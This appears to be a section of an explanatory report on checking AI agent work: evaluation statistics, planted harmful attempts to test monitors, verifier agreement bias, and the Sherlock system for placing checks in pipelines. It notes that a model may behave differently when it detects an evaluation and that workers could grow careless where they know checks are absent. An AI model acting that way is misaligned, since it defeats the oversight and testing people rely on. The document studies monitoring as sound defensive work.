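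The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that a small group of prompts caused most failures, while 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had none in three tries. If a team runs 300 tasks 100 times each, and every task always ends the same way, its 30,000 clean runs give no more evidence than 300 would. They support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, not under 1 in 10,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that one result published by OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task, and that a reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials.

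Planting harmful attempts can keep the number of test runs manageable. If workers attempt harm in at most 1% of runs and the monitor misses at most 1% of those attempts, harm gets through in at most 1 in 10,000 runs. About 370 ordinary runs without a harmful attempt and 370 planted attempts without a miss would support that claim with 95% confidence. But the planted attempts must be as hard to detect as real ones, and the agents must behave as they would outside the test. Kaur warns that a model may behave differently when it detects an evaluation.

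### A verifier that judged well and barely helped

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models that judge an agent's work from its actions and screenshots. The standard verifier had over 91% recall on finished runs. Recall here means the share of successful runs that the verifier approved, whereas in earlier sections it means the share of faulty work to which a checker objects. A verifier that approved everything would have 100% recall by the paper's definition and 0% by the earlier one.

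The verifiers approved too often, a tendency Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. Many verifiers passed about half of the failed runs, depending on the model and task. Taking the most common of eight verdicts hardly helped, because the same model tended to repeat its mistakes.

The standard verifier then supervised agents at work. On a set of web tasks, it checked the result whenever the agent declared itself finished, and could send the work back with feedback. Success rose from 45% to 46%, while token use rose by half. On desktop tasks, success rose from 22% to 24%. On a robot task, it fell from 24% to 16%, a difference of only 4 successes in 50 attempts.

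A verifier can improve results only by objecting to failures. On the web tasks, the verifier approved flawed work in about 30% of tasks. Since the agent alone failed 55%, the verifier must have objected to roughly 25 failures in every 100 tasks, yet it produced a net gain of only one success. Most of its objections must not have led to repairs, or new damage must have cancelled the repairs. Testing a verifier on finished runs measures whether its verdicts are right, but not whether the agent can use them.

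A stricter verifier helped more. Before judging a run, it described what good work would involve, based only on the task and the opening screenshot. For one model, this step reduced approval of successful runs from 94% to 88% but increased detection of failures from 55% to 76%. With such a verifier, agents completed 54% of the web tasks but used 2.2 times as many tokens as they originally had. The study didn't test what the agents could have done with the extra tokens on their own. Its models are now old, and GPT-5, one of the newest it tested, already detected 78% of failures without the extra step.

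### How Sherlock places its checks

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, November 2025) is a four-stage system that decides which steps of a pipeline to check and how to check them.

**Finding the steps where errors matter most.** Ro and colleagues ran each pipeline normally, then planted a fault in one step and reran everything after it. They changed the step's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output, matching the mix of faults to how often each kind occurs in real traces. A step's vulnerability is the average drop in final accuracy when it has a fault. Across more than 100 pipelines, the last step was the most vulnerable, because no later step could correct its errors, and the first step was second. Among the middle steps, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable. Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with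 the most inputs, until it reaches its budget. This helps keep premise 2 true by limiting the burden that checks place on the rest of the pipeline.

**Choosing a verifier for each step.** The options include self-review, a critique from a larger model, a vote among several answers and a debate. Sherlock scores each one as

accuracy gain − λ × cost

where λ says how much accuracy the team demands for each unit of cost. Suppose self-review gains 5 points for 2 cents and a debate gains 8 points for 10 cents. If λ is 0.5 points per cent, self-review wins by 4 to 3. If λ is 0.1, the debate wins by 7 to 4.8. A small trained model predicts the best choice from the task's prompt. This protects premise 1, because it avoids verifiers that would make the result worse, and also premise 2.

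**Running ahead** means starting later steps while the check is still pending. If a check takes 10 minutes and the next two steps take 4 minutes each, waiting for the check takes 18 minutes in total. Running ahead takes 10 minutes if the check passes and 18 if it fails and the two steps must be rerun. With a 70% pass rate, the average is 12.4 minutes, with an average of 2.4 minutes of work discarded. This protects the part of premise 2 that concerns time.

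**Rolling back.** If the verifier changes the output substantially, Sherlock discards the later work and restarts from the revised version. This protects premise 1, because the pipeline still acts on a late verdict. For code and mathematics, Sherlock rolls back after any revision, because simple similarity measures couldn't establish whether two answers were equivalent.

Ro and colleagues report that Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over unchecked pipelines and cost 26.0% less than a search-based method of adding checks. Letting the pipeline continue while checks ran, instead of waiting for them, cut the average time to a verified result by 22% to 49% on three benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark, the average time fell by 31%, but the time within which 99% of tasks finished fell by only 5.5%.

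Placement matters because verifiers can be slow and expensive. In Sherlock, a single verifier on a single output multiplied latency by up to 28.9 and cost by up to 53.2, and the more expensive verifiers weren't always more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found a multiple of only 1.25, partly because their baseline was a long coding run, while Sherlock's was one answer from a small model. Sherlock's main worker was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is weak by current standards, so the gains from checking may be smaller with a strong worker.

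### What Sherlock leaves exposed

Sherlock does little to support premise 3. Workers could still become careless if they knew which steps it checks, and only the test with fresh runs would reveal this.

Premise 4 is also at risk, because a rollback forwards the verifier's revision even if the original was right. One of Ro and colleagues' smaller tests suggests that having a checker choose an existing answer is safer than having it write a new one. On tool-use tasks, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 39.7% when a judge model combined several answers into a new one, but rose to 71.4% when the same model had to pick an existing answer. Zhang and colleagues restricted their critic further, letting it run its own checks but not change the work.

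Running ahead of the checker adds a risk, because a rollback can't undo everything. Although the shop can discard a draft checkout page, it can't recall an email that gave customers a faulty discount code. Steps that can't be undone should wait for the checker's verdict, even if the whole job takes longer.
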